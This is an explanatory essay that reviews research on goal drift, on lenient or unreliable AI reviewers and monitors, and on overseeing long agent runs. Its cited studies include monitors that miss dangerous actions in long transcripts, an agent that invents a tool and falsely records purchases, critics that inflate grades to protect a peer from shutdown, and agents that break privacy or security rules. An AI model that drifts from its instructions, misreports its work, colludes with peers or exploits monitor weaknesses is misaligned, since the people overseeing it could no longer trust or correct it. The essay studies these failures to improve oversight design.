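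For each request, the software could first show the lead the exact command and the affected records, and show the reviewer's recommendation only after the lead has made an initial decision. This would probably reduce the risk that the lead follows a bad recommendation, though it would take longer. If the lead doesn't answer, the software should treat that as a refusal, so the customer table stays in place overnight.

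## Do models hold to their instructions as a run grows longer?

If a model follows its instructions as closely on day six as on day one, the billing project needs fewer of these precautions, and the lead can keep one reviewer throughout and worry mainly about ordinary mistakes. Otherwise, the case for short-lived reviewers and fixed rules is much stronger. Researchers have mostly studied this question in worker models rather than reviewers, and over much less text than ten days of review would produce.

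### A stock trader under pressure

Arike and colleagues had models manage the portfolio of a fictional investment firm. The system prompt gave each model one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In each simulated quarter, the model read news and a list of stocks with growth forecasts, looked up the companies' emissions, and decided what to buy and sell. The fast-growing stocks belonged to heavy emitters, so the model couldn't pursue both high profits and low emissions.

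The researchers applied two kinds of pressure, one of which came from messages. News articles described rival funds that had prospered after dropping their environmental rules, and a pension fund wrote that it needed a 7 per cent return to pay its retirees. Once the model had begun to drift, further articles praised its new strategy. No message told the model to change its goal. About once every five quarters, the firm's management also wrote that no investments were available. This showed the model that management was present and could have changed the goal, much as the billing lead could change the test rule but hasn't.

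The other kind of pressure, *goal switching*, came from the model's own earlier work. The system prompt told it to maximise profit until the firm had $5 billion under management, and then to minimise emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The model had to detect on its own when it had reached the target. By then its context window held many quarters of its own profit-seeking decisions.

To measure drift, the researchers compared each run with a baseline run in which the model pursued its assigned goal without any pressure. If $\phi$ is the share of the available budget that the model put into stocks that suited this goal, the score for *drift by action* is

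$$\max(0,\ \phi_{\text{baseline}} - \phi_{\text{test}})$$

A model that invested 80 per cent of its budget correctly in the baseline and 60 per cent under pressure would score 0.2. A score of 1 would mean complete drift.

*Drift by inaction* covers stocks that the model should have sold after the switch but kept. If these made up 35 per cent of its final portfolio, compared with 5 per cent in the baseline, the model would score 0.3. A billing reviewer could also fail in both ways. It might accept an untested change, or notice that it had wrongly accepted one on day four and leave it in place.

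The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the system prompt only stated the goal, all four drifted during 30 quarters of pressure from messages. Their drift scores were between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was low emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 when it was profit. The more capable models drifted more in the profit version, where Sonnet and GPT-4o both scored above 0.9 and the two smaller models scored between 0.5 and 0.6.

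Drift under these messages almost disappeared when the researchers added to the prompt that this was the model's "one and only goal" and that it should completely ignore the other goal. The billing lead could write "reject any change without a test, even if the worker promises one later" instead of relying on the bare rule. The messages that caused the most drift were appeals to help somebody, such as the pensioners. A worker that asks for help to meet a deadline would be making a similar appeal.

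Goal switching was harder for the models, even with the firm prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of profit-seeking. Sonnet never drifted by action in 240 runs, and it drifted only slightly by inaction after a profit phase of 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. The study's best-known result is Sonnet's near-perfect record over more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest version.

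This is encouraging, but 100,000 tokens is a short run by current standards. The benchmark runs that Salle and colleagues studied took hours and could produce several times as many tokens. Arike and colleagues concluded that their simulation was too simple to measure drift reliably in a model as capable as Sonnet, and advised against using it to compare later models.

### Distance or habit

All four models drifted more after a longer profit phase, but the instruction's distance back in the context window explains little of the effect. When the researchers replaced the whole profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, the models drifted much less, apart from Haiku's failure to sell old stocks.

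They then tested whether models copy their own earlier behaviour. They kept the incoming messages from the profit phase but replaced the model's replies with repeated nonsense. A model that copied these replies would keep writing nonsense, fail to use its trading tools, and receive the maximum drift score. Drift rose with the number of nonsense replies and tended to be greatest in the models that had drifted most in the original experiment.

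Arike and colleagues think pattern-matching is the main cause of the drift, but they call this experiment only suggestive, because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. Copying nonsense is also rather different from gradually adopting a worse standard of judgement.

If they are right, the content of a reviewer's history matters more than its length. A run of strict verdicts might even help a billing reviewer stay strict. In the simulation, models under pressure from messages could stay on course by repeating what they had done before, but they had to break a habit to switch goals. The billing reviewer would face the harder case after several days of good work from the worker, because its history would be almost all approvals and it would need to refuse the tax-table change.

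### Newer models and a weaker model's record

*Inherited Goal Drift* repeated the stock-trading experiment in 2026 with GPT-4o mini and several newer models. It measured drift separately in each quarter, so a model could recover fully after a bad period:

$$\text{drift} = 0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{\text{assigned} - \text{competing}}{\text{total}}$$

Here "assigned" and "competing" are the amounts invested in stocks that suit each goal. A model with 70 per cent of its investment in stocks that suit the assigned goal and 30 per cent in stocks that suit the competing goal scores 0.3.

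When messages pressured the models for 30 quarters, GPT-4o mini drifted again, but all the newer models showed zero or very little drift. This result does not by itself show that developers have largely solved the problem.

The researchers then took a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 quarters and had each newer model continue it for ten more. The newer model had the original system prompt, with the correct goal, but its context window also held GPT-4o mini's decisions. The researchers also tested whether models would adopt a new goal when the system prompt changed, and whether they would obey the system prompt when a user's message contradicted it.

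| Model | Continuing the drifted run | After a change to the system prompt | When a user contradicts the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returned to the correct goal | Followed the new goal | Always followed the system prompt |
| GPT-5-mini | Returned to the correct goal | Followed the new goal | Always followed the system prompt |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopted the drift | Kept to the old goal | Third-best at following the system prompt |
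| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adopted the drift | Followed the new goal | Usually followed the user |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Usually recognised the goal but struggled to pursue it | Followed the new goal | Usually followed the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Usually recognised the goal but struggled to pursue it | Usually followed the new goal | Did better than without reasoning |

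A model can evidently resist arguments and still follow a bad example. Qwen3-235B kept to its instructions through 30 quarters of emails and news articles when its own record was good, but departed from them when it took over a record in which another model had already done so.

In a harder version, the models continued a run in which GPT-4o mini had switched goals after 32 quarters. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters. Most of the others recognised the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but they didn't sell the unsuitable stocks they had inherited. A replacement reviewer in the billing project could make the same mistake if it rejected every new untested change but never reopened the ones its predecessor had let through.

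In one test, the researchers rewrote the goal in the system prompt after 15 quarters without sending the model a message about it. Qwen3-235B consistently kept pursuing the old goal, and so did Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning. If the billing lead's software made an authorised revision by simply replacing version one of the mandate with version two, a reviewer that had spent days giving verdicts under version one might not notice. Announcing the change in a new message would be an easy precaution, although the researchers didn't test it.

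AI judges can have a similar problem when plans change. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge agents' work, found that when a user changed a request partway through a task, weaker judges often prioritized how well the agent had carried out the original plan.

Training a reviewer to rank its principal above everyone else may not prevent drift, judging by the last column of the table. Qwen3-235B was fairly good at following the system prompt over a contradictory user, yet it drifted in several settings. The Gemini models were poor at this but drifted less than Qwen3-235B. A strong instruction hierarchy may have helped the GPT models, but it didn't predict drift across the whole group.

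Whether models inherited drift also depended on the task. In a second simulation, the models ordered the queue in a hospital emergency room. The system prompt told them to put insured patients first, while messages and the deaths of critically ill patients pushed them to treat the sickest first. Most models that took over from a drifted GPT-4o mini returned to the assigned rule. Only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift in the version with pressure from messages, and only Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning failed to recover fully after a goal switch.

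The researchers suspect that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than managing a portfolio. If so, the billing reviewer may keep to its test rule, which is also simple, more reliably than to its instructions about which unusual changes to refer to the lead. However, these runs used only five random variations of each condition, and even the newer models date from 2025.

### When an instruction conflicts with a model's values

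In the emergency-room test, a model that drifted would treat sicker patients sooner, and models may be more willing to abandon an instruction that conflicts with values they learned in training. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The agent ran on GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 or Grok Code Fast 1, and each run had 12 programming tasks in random order.

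The system prompt contained a rule that favoured one value over another. In a payment service, for example, one version of the rule required the worker's code to recheck a user's login token before every sensitive operation, while the opposite version forbade the recheck because it slowed the service down. In half the experiments, the code contained comments against whichever rule the worker had received. These ranged from a fellow developer's friendly tip to a formal notice about legal compliance. The researchers ran each condition ten times per model.

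| Rule in the system prompt | What the comments favoured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Put test passwords in the code, for convenience | Security | GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 broke the rule increasingly often |
| Skip the extra login check, for speed | Security | GPT-5 mini went from no violations to 100% by step nine, and the others rarely broke the rule |
| Send out user data without anonymising it | Privacy | GPT-5 mini broke the rule almost every time, and Haiku 4.5 also drifted substantially |
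| Anonymise all user data | Usefulness of the data | Grok broke the rule, and the others almost never did |
| Keep passwords out of the code, or repeat the login check | Convenience or speed | All three models drifted little |

GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 gave up rules that weakened security or privacy far more readily than rules that protected them. Grok did not follow this pattern. It left user data identifiable, although its instructions allowed no exceptions, and explained in its messages that it was doing so to preserve the data for machine learning.

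Violations tended to increase as a run went on, especially under pressure. Saebo and colleagues list accumulated context as one of three factors that contribute to drift, along with conflicting values and adversarial pressure, but its effect was much less consistent than that of pressure. Their design can't separate the effect of a run's length from the effect of its content, because every task brought more comments against the rule, and once a model had broken the rule, its violations became part of the context.

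Some of the violations may have been mistakes. GPT-5 mini and Grok left out the required test passwords more often as the run went on, even when no comments opposed the rule. But when a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, looked for deliberate violations, it didn't find a similar increase. The researchers counted violations mainly with a fixed text search because they found it more reliable than this AI judge. That slightly favours using conventional programs wherever a rule allows it.

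The strongest comments test whether a model accepts an unverified claim of authority as well as whether it keeps to its instructions. One said that outside auditors had found a critical privacy problem, that the legal department was involved, and that a ban on unanonymised data was "effective immediately". A conscientious human programmer might also stop following the old rule after reading this, or at least ask somebody. A signed mandate would give the billing reviewer a way to check whether such a claim was genuine.

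The billing reviewer's two main rules favour caution, so on this evidence GPT-5 mini or Haiku 4.5 would probably keep to them better than to rules that favoured carelessness. Either model might be less likely to keep to the lead's 24-hour allowance for tax-table tests, because a reviewer that valued caution could drift back to rejecting changes that the lead has expressly permitted. Drift can therefore make a reviewer too strict as well as too lenient, and a company that watches only for wrongful approvals would miss wrongful rejections. Appeals to helpfulness like those in the stock-trading experiment would push the billing reviewer towards leniency, and neither experiment shows which influence would be stronger.

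### Binding drift and commitment drift

A model might also fail to apply a rule that is still in its context window. Arjmandi distinguishes two kinds of goal drift. In *binding drift*, the context window contains both the goal and the object it concerns, but the model fails to connect them. In *commitment drift*, the intention drops out of later steps, which can happen even when the context is short and states the goal prominently.

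Suppose that on day five the billing reviewer can see the deletion rule and its notes on the archive job. It shows binding drift if it doesn't connect the rule with the customer table that the job is about to delete, and commitment drift if it has stopped checking for deletions altogether.

Binding drift and commitment drift need different remedies. For binding drift, the software could list, directly beside the rule, every table and archive job that the rule covers. That would help more than another exact copy of the mandate, which wouldn't cure the drift because the reviewer already has the rule. For commitment drift, Arjmandi recommends storing the commitment outside the model and having a program carry it out, as the plan store did in his game experiments.

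Arjmandi's experiments didn't demonstrate binding drift. Removing the mechanism that linked goals to objects made no measurable difference from one action to the next. In a second game, the agent's adherence to its goal was 0.964 both with and without the mechanism. Ordinary code still determined which object each click had hit, so binding errors could not appear. Distinguishing the two kinds of drift is useful for diagnosing a failure, but these results don't show how often binding drift occurs without such code.

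### Reviewers with long records to read

Several studies from 2026 test reviewers directly, though usually on a single judgement of a finished record. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, varied the length of an agent's session from 2 to 64 turns. Seven AI monitors each compared two runs of the same request and had to block it if the agent's answer depended on another customer's private data. They had an explicit rule for the comparison, and guessing would be right half the time.

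Two monitors, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, lost up to 39 percentage points as the sessions grew from 2 turns to 64, and ended barely above chance. The other five stayed about the same or improved by up to 9 points. The average across all seven fell smoothly, but no individual monitor followed that pattern. Results on short sessions did not predict which monitors would fail, so a company would have to test its chosen model at the session length it intended to use.

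Stronger models also do worse with longer records. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger found that frontier models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, missed dangerous actions by coding agents more often in longer transcripts. Real transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier benchmarks for monitors rarely went above 100,000, so those benchmarks probably overstated how well monitors work. Training models directly on long transcripts brought only modest improvements, according to a post on *Classifier Context Rot*, and much of the gain probably came from peculiarities of the test.

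Other monitors erred in the opposite direction. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) artificially lengthened the records of agents that made bank transfers. Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless records higher suspicion scores than malicious ones. A billing reviewer with this problem would waste the lead's time on false alarms and still let bad changes through.

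In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, judges had to choose the better of two agents' records. Their accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several did worse than chance. Accuracy fell most for language models that read both records together, which doubled the amount of text.

It is tempting to blame all of this on the reviewer's attention, but longer tasks may simply be harder to judge. *StepShield* (2026) measured how promptly different detectors noticed that an agent had gone wrong. One was an AI judge and another, StaticGuard, was a static analyser, a program that applies fixed checks. Their scores for timely detection were as follows:

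| Length of the agent's record | AI judge | Static analyser |
|---|---|---|
| 3–8 steps | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| 9–14 steps | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| 15–20 steps | 0.47 | 0.18 |

A static analyser's score fell by 47 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for the AI judge. A static analyser has no attention that could lapse, so at least some of the decline must come from the cases themselves. Experiments that lengthened otherwise similar records, such as Xu's, give better evidence about the effect of length.

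*StepShield* also varied how much history the AI judge received. The judge scored 0.52 when it saw only the current step, 0.59 when it also saw the five steps before it, and 0.55 when it saw the entire record. This supports giving a reviewer less than the entire record, but in the billing project a limit of five steps would hide the earlier changes that put the old customer table at risk.

These results show that a long record can make a reviewer worse at finding what matters, which a project lead could mistake for drift. They don't measure drift in the reviewer, because each judge started fresh, without earlier verdicts of its own to copy or days of promises from the worker. *AgentHorizon* (2026), another benchmark of judges on long computer tasks, focuses on subtle near-misses in its main comparison and leaves out gradual drift even in the agents under review.

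### From thousands of tokens to ten days

If drift followed a known curve, the billing lead could measure it over a few hours and calculate the risk for day ten. The simplest model gives every step the same small, independent chance of failure. At 0.1 per cent per step, an agent would have about a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 steps. Chen and colleagues' survey found that real agents depart from this model. Some show measurable signs of strain before they fail, so the risk at each step isn't constant, and failures can cluster at a particular stage of a task.

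The survey cites Vending-Bench, in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model fell into a destructive loop in some runs and rarely recovered. These breakdowns weren't clearly connected to the context window filling up. Chen and colleagues conclude that there is no general, empirically validated theory of long-run degradation, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict what triggers a collapse.

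This makes averages hard to use. Suppose a company tested 100 reviewers and found that, late in the run, they wrongly accepted 10 per cent of untested changes. Each reviewer might have accepted one untested change in ten, or ten reviewers might have accepted all of them while the other 90 accepted none. The billing lead has only one reviewer. Checking a few of its verdicts would quickly reveal if it was accepting every untested change, but could easily miss a steady 10 per cent error rate.

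Token counts also leave out much of what happens over ten days. The stock-trading experiments let a history build up inside a context window, but they didn't combine this with repeated compaction, notes the model wrote for itself, and a change of the underlying model partway through. A quiet reviewer might go through several of these events in two days while using fewer tokens than a busy coding agent uses in two hours.

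Of the results on workers, inheritance is probably the most relevant to a reviewer, because a reviewer spends its whole run reading what another agent has done. But the experiment placed GPT-4o mini's decisions in the new model's context as if the new model had made them itself in earlier turns. The billing reviewer would receive the worker's actions as material to judge, so they may influence it less.

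The experiment more closely resembles a change of reviewer. If the company replaced the billing reviewer's model on day six but kept the old session, the new model would inherit its predecessor's verdicts, as the newer traders inherited GPT-4o mini's portfolio. Starting a new session with the original mandate would avoid this, provided the handover left out the old verdicts.

There is some direct evidence that other agents' text can affect a reviewer. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) had AI judges rate identical answers with and without the messages that other agents had written to the answering agent. Some judges were more generous when they saw the messages, and others were harsher.

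## Does working with the same agent bend the reviewer's judgement?

By day six the billing reviewer has read hundreds of the worker's explanations and accepted nearly all of its changes, so it may take "tests to follow" as a promise from a reliable colleague. That trust can be reasonable, because a worker that has kept its promises all week will probably keep the next one, and a reviewer asked to estimate risk should take that into account. But the lead's test rule makes no exception for reliable workers, so a reviewer that relaxes it out of trust has drifted from its instructions.

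Most experiments on AI judges are far too short to show whether working with the same agent bends a reviewer's judgement. One of the few cases of an AI supervising another for months comes from an office shop.

### A manager for an AI shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop run by an AI agent, a version of Claude named Claudius, in the company's San Francisco office and later also in New York and London. Anthropic ran the project with Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in real businesses. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, and employees talked it into selling goods far below cost. For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius newer models, better tools and a manager, another AI agent named Seymour Cash.

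Cash was the reviewer and Claudius was the worker. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel where the two agents discussed strategy. Cash also ruled on Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently. In one message, Cash told Claudius that every financial decision needed approval and that no price could leave a margin below 50 per cent. But Cash was also trying to reach a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter, which gave it a reason to let sales through.

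After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved. Cash refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment. However, it approved about eight requests for each one it refused, which gives an approval share of

$$\frac{8}{8+1} \approx 89\%$$

With more than 100 refusals, Cash must have approved roughly 800 requests or more.

A reviewer can approve most requests without being lenient. Auto-review approved 99 per cent of the requests in OpenAI's snapshot, and most of those were probably harmless. Cash approved 89 per cent of the requests it received, which is more worrying because they were for the kind of concession that Anthropic had appointed it to limit. But Anthropic doesn't report how many of the approvals were wrong.

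Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. A discount costs the shop part of the price, whereas a refund or a credit gives up all of it. With invented prices and starting numbers, the effect could look like this:

| Concession | Cost of each | Number before | Number after | Total cost before | Total cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | $2 | 100 | 20 | $200 | $40 |
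| Refund | $10 | 10 | 30 | $100 | $300 |
| Store credit | $10 | 10 | 20 | $100 | $200 |
| All | | | | $400 | $540 |

The manager would seem much stricter to anyone who looked only at discounts, but the shop was giving away more money. Some of the real refunds may have been owed to customers whose orders never arrived. But Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started to make money despite its manager. The billing reviewer could similarly reject untested changes as firmly as ever while granting more and more "temporary exemptions".

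The two agents also got into long conversations unrelated to their jobs. Staff sometimes woke to find that Cash and Claudius had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". The duration stated in one exchange was 12 hours and 47 minutes.

Claudius even became confused about who was chief executive. When staff voted on a name for the manager, an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for this name, and then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir was now chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to step in to give the post to Cash. The episode shows how easily an agent can lose track of whom it answers to, but it is weak evidence about how contact affects a reviewer, because the failure was the worker's and a false claim caused it.

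Cash and Claudius also made some of the same mistakes. When an engineer asked to agree in advance on a January price for a large quantity of onions, both agents were ready to sign. Another employee then told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan. Anthropic wasn't surprised by the shared mistakes, since both agents ran on the same model.

### Did the manager drift?

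It would be easy to tell this as the story of a strict manager whom an eager shopkeeper slowly wore down. Anthropic's figures can't confirm it, because they are totals for the whole period and the company published no day-by-day series of Cash's decisions. Suppose Claudius made the same number of requests every week. Each of these invented histories would produce the published share:

| Approved in the first week | Approved in the last week | Approved overall | Interpretation |
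|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 89% | 89% | Lenient from the start |
| 78% | 100% | 89% | Became more lenient |
| 100% | 78% | 89% | Became stricter |

The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart of the shop's weekly profits, with heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady profits from October. Rising profits would be a little surprising if Cash had become steadily more lenient. But Claudius had also started to research prices before quoting them and could now always see what it had paid for its stock. Either change could have hidden any losses from Cash's leniency.

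Even a weekly record of decisions would be hard to interpret. During the second phase, Anthropic moved from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, rewrote prompts, and kept changing the set-up. Employees also grew tired of pressing for deals, so their later requests may have been more reasonable.

Firmer prompts eventually fixed some of Cash's faults, including the night-long chats. This doesn't settle whether Cash had drifted, because a better prompt can also correct a manager that was poor from the beginning. In the stock-trading experiments, a firmly worded goal nearly eliminated drift under pressure from messages.

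Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made them take business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. A model would have that tendency from its first decision, before it had any history with the worker, so its judgement would have been poor from the start. This explanation is plausible, but distinguishing it from drift would require comparing approval rates for similar requests early and late in the run, under one model and one prompt, and nobody has published those rates.

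### Language that escalates

The best sign of change over time in such a shop is how the agents wrote. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines, one of them run by two operations agents under a chief executive agent. The report doesn't name this deployment, but it was probably Project Vend, because the chief executive agent's talk of an "empire" matches Cash's messages.

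These agents had worked together for months, and Andon Labs had never seen an operations agent try to overrule or sidestep the chief executive. But a worker has little reason to sidestep a manager that approves most of its requests.

Andon Labs also observed that many models used grandiose language, and that this "seemingly grows over time" as models interact with themselves and one another. In extreme cases the agents acted with such urgency that they stopped using their tools efficiently. Once, customers wanted refunds that only Andon Labs' staff could pay, and the staff didn't respond for a while. The chief executive agent wrote of a "nuclear" payment "apocalypse" and created many practically meaningless notes and tasks.

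This is a case of a supervising agent changing during a run, but Andon Labs gives no measurements and found no case in which a model acted on its power-seeking language. The worker may not have caused the change, since a model working alone has also changed during a run. In Latent Space's interview *Reality*, Andon Labs' founders recall a simulated shop that Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran alone. The model decided to close the business, saw that its account was still being charged $2 a day, and reported this to the FBI as cybercrime. When no reply came, its messages became more and more frantic.

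The simulation kept the amount of text in the model's context window constant, so the window filling up doesn't explain the escalation. One interviewer suggested that the model was reacting to the same unexplained charge over and over. In both episodes, an agent was waiting for people who didn't answer while its own alarmed messages piled up. If an agent's own text can have this effect, a notes file and a project lead who is slow to reply might be enough to make a billing reviewer escalate, even without a conversation with the worker.

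Andon Labs also used separate oversight agents, which were less exposed to these influences. They read short, overlapping stretches of the vending agents' messages and reported clear misconduct as it happened. Andon Labs kept the stretches short to save money, so the oversight agents often couldn't tell whether a vending agent was telling the truth. For example, one GPT-5 agent invented a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts and described its inputs in detail when a member of staff questioned it. To catch problems that developed over longer periods, Andon Labs periodically gave a reasoning model much longer stretches of the history. It doesn't report how much misconduct either method missed, so the oversight agents can't be compared with the chief executive.

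Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon Labs has since put a lead agent in charge of each of its shops and cafés, as a "mechanical CEO" over the agents that handle purchasing, customers and deliveries. Co-founder Lukas Petersson says the original vending machine became so reliable within six months that it was almost boring. Petersson has a business to promote, and neither he nor Lichtenberg gives figures for what the lead agents approve or refuse.

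The same article shows why a lead agent shouldn't rely on a worker's notes. Shortly before a conference, about 25 journalists sent orders to an Andon Labs agent called Vendo. It lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when it hadn't bought them, and then ordered everything in a rush the night before. A manager that read only those notes would have thought the work was going well.

### An evaluator that argued itself out of its objections

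Anthropic's engineering post on building applications describes a reviewer's work in more detail, though over hours instead of months. A planner agent turned a request of a few sentences into a full specification, a generator built the application, and an evaluator tested it. The engineer separated the generator from the evaluator because agents that graded their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when a person could see it was mediocre.

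Separating the evaluator didn't remove the leniency. At first it dismissed real faults it had found, tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. After the engineer had read the evaluator's logs and rewritten its prompt several times, it graded reasonably, but it still overlooked small layout problems and bugs in features it hadn't explored thoroughly.

The engineer found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work. This is useful evidence for having a separate reviewer.

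The design task in which the engineer used scored examples to limit drift comes closer to testing the evaluator's consistency. The generator produced a web page, the evaluator scored and critiqued it, and the generator tried again, for 5 to 15 rounds in total. Scores generally rose and then levelled off.

The engineer thought later versions tended to be better overall, but regularly preferred one from the middle of a run to the last. The evaluator's standard might have slipped. The generator might also have learned to produce designs that the evaluator rated highly but that didn't appeal to a person, since both agents had the same grading criteria in their prompts. A phrase in those criteria about "museum quality" pushed the designs towards a similar look.

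A new evaluator could help tell these explanations apart by scoring all the saved pages in shuffled order. If later pages still scored higher than earlier ones, the original evaluator probably hadn't become more generous during the run. If the scores were about the same, drift in the original evaluator's standards would be the better explanation. The engineer doesn't report such a test.

In a later version, built around the more capable Opus 4.6, the evaluator no longer graded each stage. It examined the application only after the generator had finished, then sent back comments for another round of work. One test produced a music program in about four hours for $124. The evaluator praised the design but objected that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. In the second round, it noticed that the record button still didn't capture any sound. So one round of contact with the generator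 hadn't stopped the evaluator from reporting the remaining faults, but two rounds are a very small test.

### When the worker helps to write the standard

Before each stage of building, the two agents negotiated an agreement that Anthropic's engineer called a "sprint contract". The generator wrote the first proposal, including how the evaluator could check the work. In one project, the contract for the third of ten stages had 27 criteria for a single part of the program.

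The contract is useful because a broad specification may include a level editor without defining what the editor must do. The contract turns that requirement into tests before any code exists. Once the generator has agreed to 27 tests, it can't easily claim that missing parts were optional. Anthropic's engineer found that the evaluator's reports were specific enough for the generator to act on without further investigation.

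The reviewed agent writes the first draft of the contract its work will be judged against. It may leave out whatever it expects to find difficult, and an agreeable evaluator may not notice. If each new contract were based on the last one and lost one criterion, a contract that began with 27 criteria would have 18 by the tenth stage. The evaluator could apply all 18 faithfully, and comparing its verdicts with the current contract would show no drift.

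The engineer's logs contain no sign that working with the same agent bent the evaluator's judgement. They show the evaluator keeping the work in line with the planner's specification, which, at least in principle, neither agent could negotiate away. The post doesn't report how often the evaluator demanded stricter tests, or whether contracts became easier as a project went on.

In the billing project, the worker and reviewer could reasonably negotiate which invoices a rounding test should cover, but they shouldn't be able to negotiate whether the change needs a test. It is safest to keep the lead's rules outside the contract and compare every new contract with those rules instead of with the previous contract.

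### Judging one's own work

Controlled experiments show more precisely when a model judges work leniently. The older research concerns *self-preference*, a model's tendency to favour its own output when choosing between several. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that GPT-4 could recognise text it had written, and they linked this ability to self-preference. Other researchers traced the effect to familiarity, because models rate text more highly when it is the kind they would be likely to produce. A 2025 study found that models also prefer the output of closely related systems.

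If the billing worker and reviewer ran on the same model, self-preference could make the reviewer too lenient on the worker's code. But the code would be just as familiar on day one as on day six, so this bias would show up as poor reviewing from the start rather than a decline over time.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, studied a different effect by keeping the action the same and changing only where it appeared in the conversation. In the baseline, a user showed the monitor the action in a new conversation and asked for a rating. In a second condition, the action appeared as the monitor's own previous reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In a third, the model produced the action and rated it in the same reply.

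When ten models judged code changes, emails and other actions on a computer, many rated the same action more favourably if it appeared to be their own. In one set of tests, hidden instructions had led the model to write insecure code, and monitors were five times as likely to approve the code when it appeared to be their own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

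The bias was greatest for bad work, where a reviewer most needs to be reliable. GPT-5 rated its own code patches, and the researchers ran tests to find out which were correct. They scored the ratings by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. The AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch appeared as an earlier reply, and 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated it in one reply. GPT-5 therefore ranked about 11 in 100 pairs wrongly when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply, compared with about 1 in 100 in a new conversation.

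In a new conversation, telling a monitor that it or another model had written the patch usually changed the average risk rating by no more than half a point out of ten. Giving the monitor more time to reason did not consistently help. Ratings were affected most when the monitor had actually generated the action earlier in the same conversation. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even if the patch appeared where Claude's own reply would have been.

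This is reassuring for the billing reviewer's ordinary decisions. The worker's code comes to it from outside, so the strongest form of the bias shouldn't apply. But the reviewer's old verdicts are its own replies, so the same session would be a poor place for the lead to ask on day six whether it had been right to accept a change on day four. The bias might also affect new decisions if the reviewer suggested fixes for the worker to copy, because over ten days more and more of the code would be partly the reviewer's own.

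That last point is an inference, because Khullar and colleagues used simple prompts and didn't study long runs or compaction. They think this failure is fairly easy to avoid by moving the action and its transcript into a new context.

### Judging a colleague with a good record

A reviewer may also favour another agent because the two have worked well together. This effect is the most likely to grow during a run, since a good working relationship takes time to develop. Potter and colleagues (2026) tested something similar, and *Peer Preservation in LLMs* reports an independent replication.

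In these experiments a "critic" agent had to assess another agent, its "peer". In one task the critic had to summarise a year of the peer's financial results and give a grade from A to C. The results showed steady losses, so the company's guidelines called for a C, and a C meant the peer would be shut down. In another task the critic scored 20 of the peer's answers, which the researchers had designed to fall below the pass mark.

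The critic also learned about its history with the peer. The trust score was 9.5 out of 10 for a cooperative partner, 5.2 for a mixed relationship and 2.1 for an uncooperative partner. In one version, the critic got this information only from a summary of its memories, which it retrieved before starting the task.

The replication used GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. Critics biased their assessments in the peer's favour whatever the relationship, and more so when it had been good. The replication confirmed the direction of the effect in most of its scenarios, but not its size. Gemini 3 Flash's results differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points. Potter and colleagues also got different results for this model when they reran their own unchanged set-up, possibly because Google had changed the model without renaming it.

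Four models were about as lenient when grading a human employee who would be fired for a low score as when grading another AI, so loyalty between AIs doesn't seem to be the reason. The sympathy may come from the threat of harm as much as from the relationship. Some models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, refused certain tasks because they considered the shutdown unethical.

When the billing reviewer rejects a change, the consequence is less drastic because the worker only has to write a test. The effect could therefore be much weaker. The critics had also only read about their past collaboration, rather than actually working together for ten days. Real contact might influence a model more or less than a summary does, and these experiments can't show which.

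Fresh starts have a weakness, because a short description of a good relationship was enough to bias a critic that had no conversation with its peer. If the handover to a new billing reviewer says that the worker "has been excellent and always adds its tests", the new reviewer may pick up some of the old one's leniency along with the facts.

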